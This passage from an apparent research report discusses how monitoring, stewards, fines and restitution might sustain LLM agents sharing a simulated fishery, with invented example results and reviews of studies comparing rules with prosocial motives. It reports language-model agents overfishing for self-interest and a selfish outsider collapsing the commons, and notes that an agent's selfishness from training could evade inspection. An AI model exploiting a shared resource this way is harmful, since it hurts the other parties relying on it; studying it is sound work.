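- Monitoring: the program either announces every agent's catch by name or shows only the stock.
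- Steward: either nobody leads, or the program picks one ordinary agent at random to propose a quota and open the discussion. The steward sees only what the others see.
- Sanction: the group has none, a fine or restitution. A majority vote imposes either sanction before the fish breed. The fine takes the income from the offender's whole catch that month, and restitution puts the whole catch back.

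This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. Running each with and without an outsider makes 24.

Both sanctions take the same amount from the offender in the month of the offence, so comparing them shows what returning the fish adds. Every prompt should state the current sustainable catch, so that a steward's quota doesn't give agents a new number. Agents without monitoring can still vote on a sanction, but they have to guess whom to blame. The number of honest agents they punish is therefore worth reporting.

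Half of the outsider runs could use a script that takes 30 tons every month. The other half could use a language model told to maximise its income, since a script can't respond to a fine.

The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. They give average survival in months, with an outsider present.

| Invented example | No sanction | Fine | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring, no steward | 3 | 3 | 4 |
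| Monitoring only | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Steward only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring and steward | 5 | 6 | 11 |

In the first two rows, monitoring alone adds one month and restitution alone adds one month. If the two effects simply added up, the combination would last 5 months. It lasts 11, so the interaction is

(11 − 4) − (4 − 3) = 6 months.

This would probably be because voters can return the right catch only if they know who took it. For the fine, the same calculation gives (5 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 1 month. An experimenter who reported only averages would say that monitoring adds 3.3 months without a steward, which is not the effect in any of the three columns.

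The steward adds two months if there is neither monitoring nor a sanction, but only one if the agents can see the catches. The effects of the steward and monitoring therefore partly overlap in this example. The steward adds nothing to monitoring with restitution, but a twelve-month game leaves little room for improvement there. A longer game would show whether the steward is redundant. On these invented results, a designer would choose monitoring and restitution without a steward.

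The runs without an outsider show how much each institution harms a group that would have behaved well anyway. If these groups survive in every condition but catch less when fines are possible, the fines make honest agents too cautious.

Some levers may weaken each other. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes an irrigation game by Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer can take water out of turn and the next in line can pay to check. A heavier fine makes stealing unprofitable with less checking, so the second farmer checks less. With the lake's temptation of 6 tons, stealing breaks even when the neighbour checks half the time if the fine is 12 tons, and a quarter of the time if it is 24. The expected fine is 6 tons either way, so doubling the fine may reduce checking without reducing theft. This can't happen in the design above, because the program monitors for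 free, but an experimenter could make it possible by having agents pay to see a catch.

With 20 runs in each of the 24 conditions, the test needs 480 runs and up to 28,800 decisions about how much to catch, plus the talk and the votes. The design uses these runs efficiently, because all 240 runs with an outsider help to measure the average effect of monitoring. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. If that is too many runs, leaving out the steward halves the number of conditions and keeps the comparison between monitoring and sanctions.

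### Better institutions or better agents

Institutions are useful partly because a designer can set the rules of a shared resource but often can't retrain or re-prompt the agents that other people send to it. The mechanisms in *CoopEval* worked on agents told to be selfish. The position paper on institutional design adds that individually well-aligned agents can still cause harm together. It does not call for more punishment, and it gives punishment no more attention than whether agents can understand a sanction, accept it as legitimate and recover from it.

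Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, argue that a large population of agents will organise itself one way or another, so designers should choose the organisation. In their system, about ten thousand research agents share one pool of computing credit. Lead agents submit proposals, a panel of model judges scores them, and the winners receive a budget before they start work. Such a budget resembles a quota more than a sanction. But they haven't yet compared the system with an unorganised population with the same amount of computing, and they support their preference for institutions over instructions with the market result, which involved only two firms.

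Huang and colleagues make the opposing case, that rules have a limit which only better motives can overcome. Their theorem concerns situations that a rule can't tell apart. Let W*(ω) be the highest total payoff possible in situation ω, and W_S(M, ω) the total payoff in the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under a mechanism M. The average loss is

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W_S(M, ω)]

The theorem states that Δ(M) is above zero for every mechanism if two conditions hold. First, a mechanism must apply the same rule to situations it can't distinguish. Second, under any such rule, there must be a positive probability of situations in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium for selfish agents.

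An average loss follows almost directly from the second condition, that selfish agents sometimes fail to reach the best outcome. The important question is therefore whether that condition holds in a given case, and Huang and colleagues accept that it fails if a contract can cover everything relevant. On a lake with a meter and known regrowth, a program can enforce the right catch, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a loss.

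They propose agents that care about the group as well as themselves. Such an agent maximises

V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff, W the group's total payoff and λ the weight it gives to the group. On the GovSim lake, taking 20 tons instead of 10 raises u by 6 and lowers W by 10. The agent holds back if 6 − 10λ is below zero, so λ has to exceed 0.6. A smaller λ still helps. At 0.3 the remaining temptation is 3 tons, and a fine that goes to the other agents needs to be only half as large as before.

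Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how models play simple two-player games with no special prompt. It was about 4 for GPT-4o, but between 0 and 0.11 for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. If those values carried over to the lake, these last four models would overfish unless something else stopped them.

In GovSimContract, Huang and colleagues told selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial ones to maximise the group's total catch. Replacing an all-selfish group with an all-prosocial one raised total gain by about 120 and survival by 4.2 months, averaged over all contract conditions. Unenforced agreements raised total gain by about a quarter as much, and enforced ones did not raise it.

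This comparison favours motives because it sets a perfectly public-spirited goal against rules that the agents wrote badly. It also starts with agents told to be selfish. Huang and colleagues tested agents told to be neither selfish nor prosocial, in a prisoner's dilemma where players also choose a level of effort that is hidden from the contract. On average, these agents reached 9% efficiency with no contract, 89% with an unenforced one and 87% with an enforced one. The prosocial instruction alone raised efficiency to almost 100%, but contracts recovered most of the loss without it.

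Motives also matter more when effort is hidden. Under enforced contracts, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents was 60 percentage points with hidden effort. When agents had no choice of effort, the gap was 16 points and could have been due to chance. This suggests using rules to govern what a meter can record, such as a catch, and relying on the agents' goals for what it can't, such as whether they share honest information about the stock.

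A prosocial goal isn't enough to coordinate a group. In the POLIS capacity experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini agents with no cap reached an efficiency of 0.997 when they pursued their own payoff and 0.825 when they pursued everyone's welfare. Some of the prosocial agents requested enough for the whole system instead of just their own task, so the combined requests exceeded the supply. The result is tentative, but well-meaning agents could easily make the same mistake when sharing a lake.

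Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, and that it gains the most when everyone else holds back. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for a prosocial instruction before admitting a newcomer. This membership rule, enforced by inspection, would itself be an institution, and it would miss an agent whose selfishness comes from training instead of its prompt.

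Repeating the factorial test's 24 conditions with a prosocial instruction for everyone except the outsider could show how far better agents reduce the need for institutions. Suppose the prosocial groups do well without sanctions when they are alone, but need restitution as much as ordinary groups when the outsider joins. That would mean better motives had replaced the rules for members, but the groups still needed as much protection from outsiders as before.
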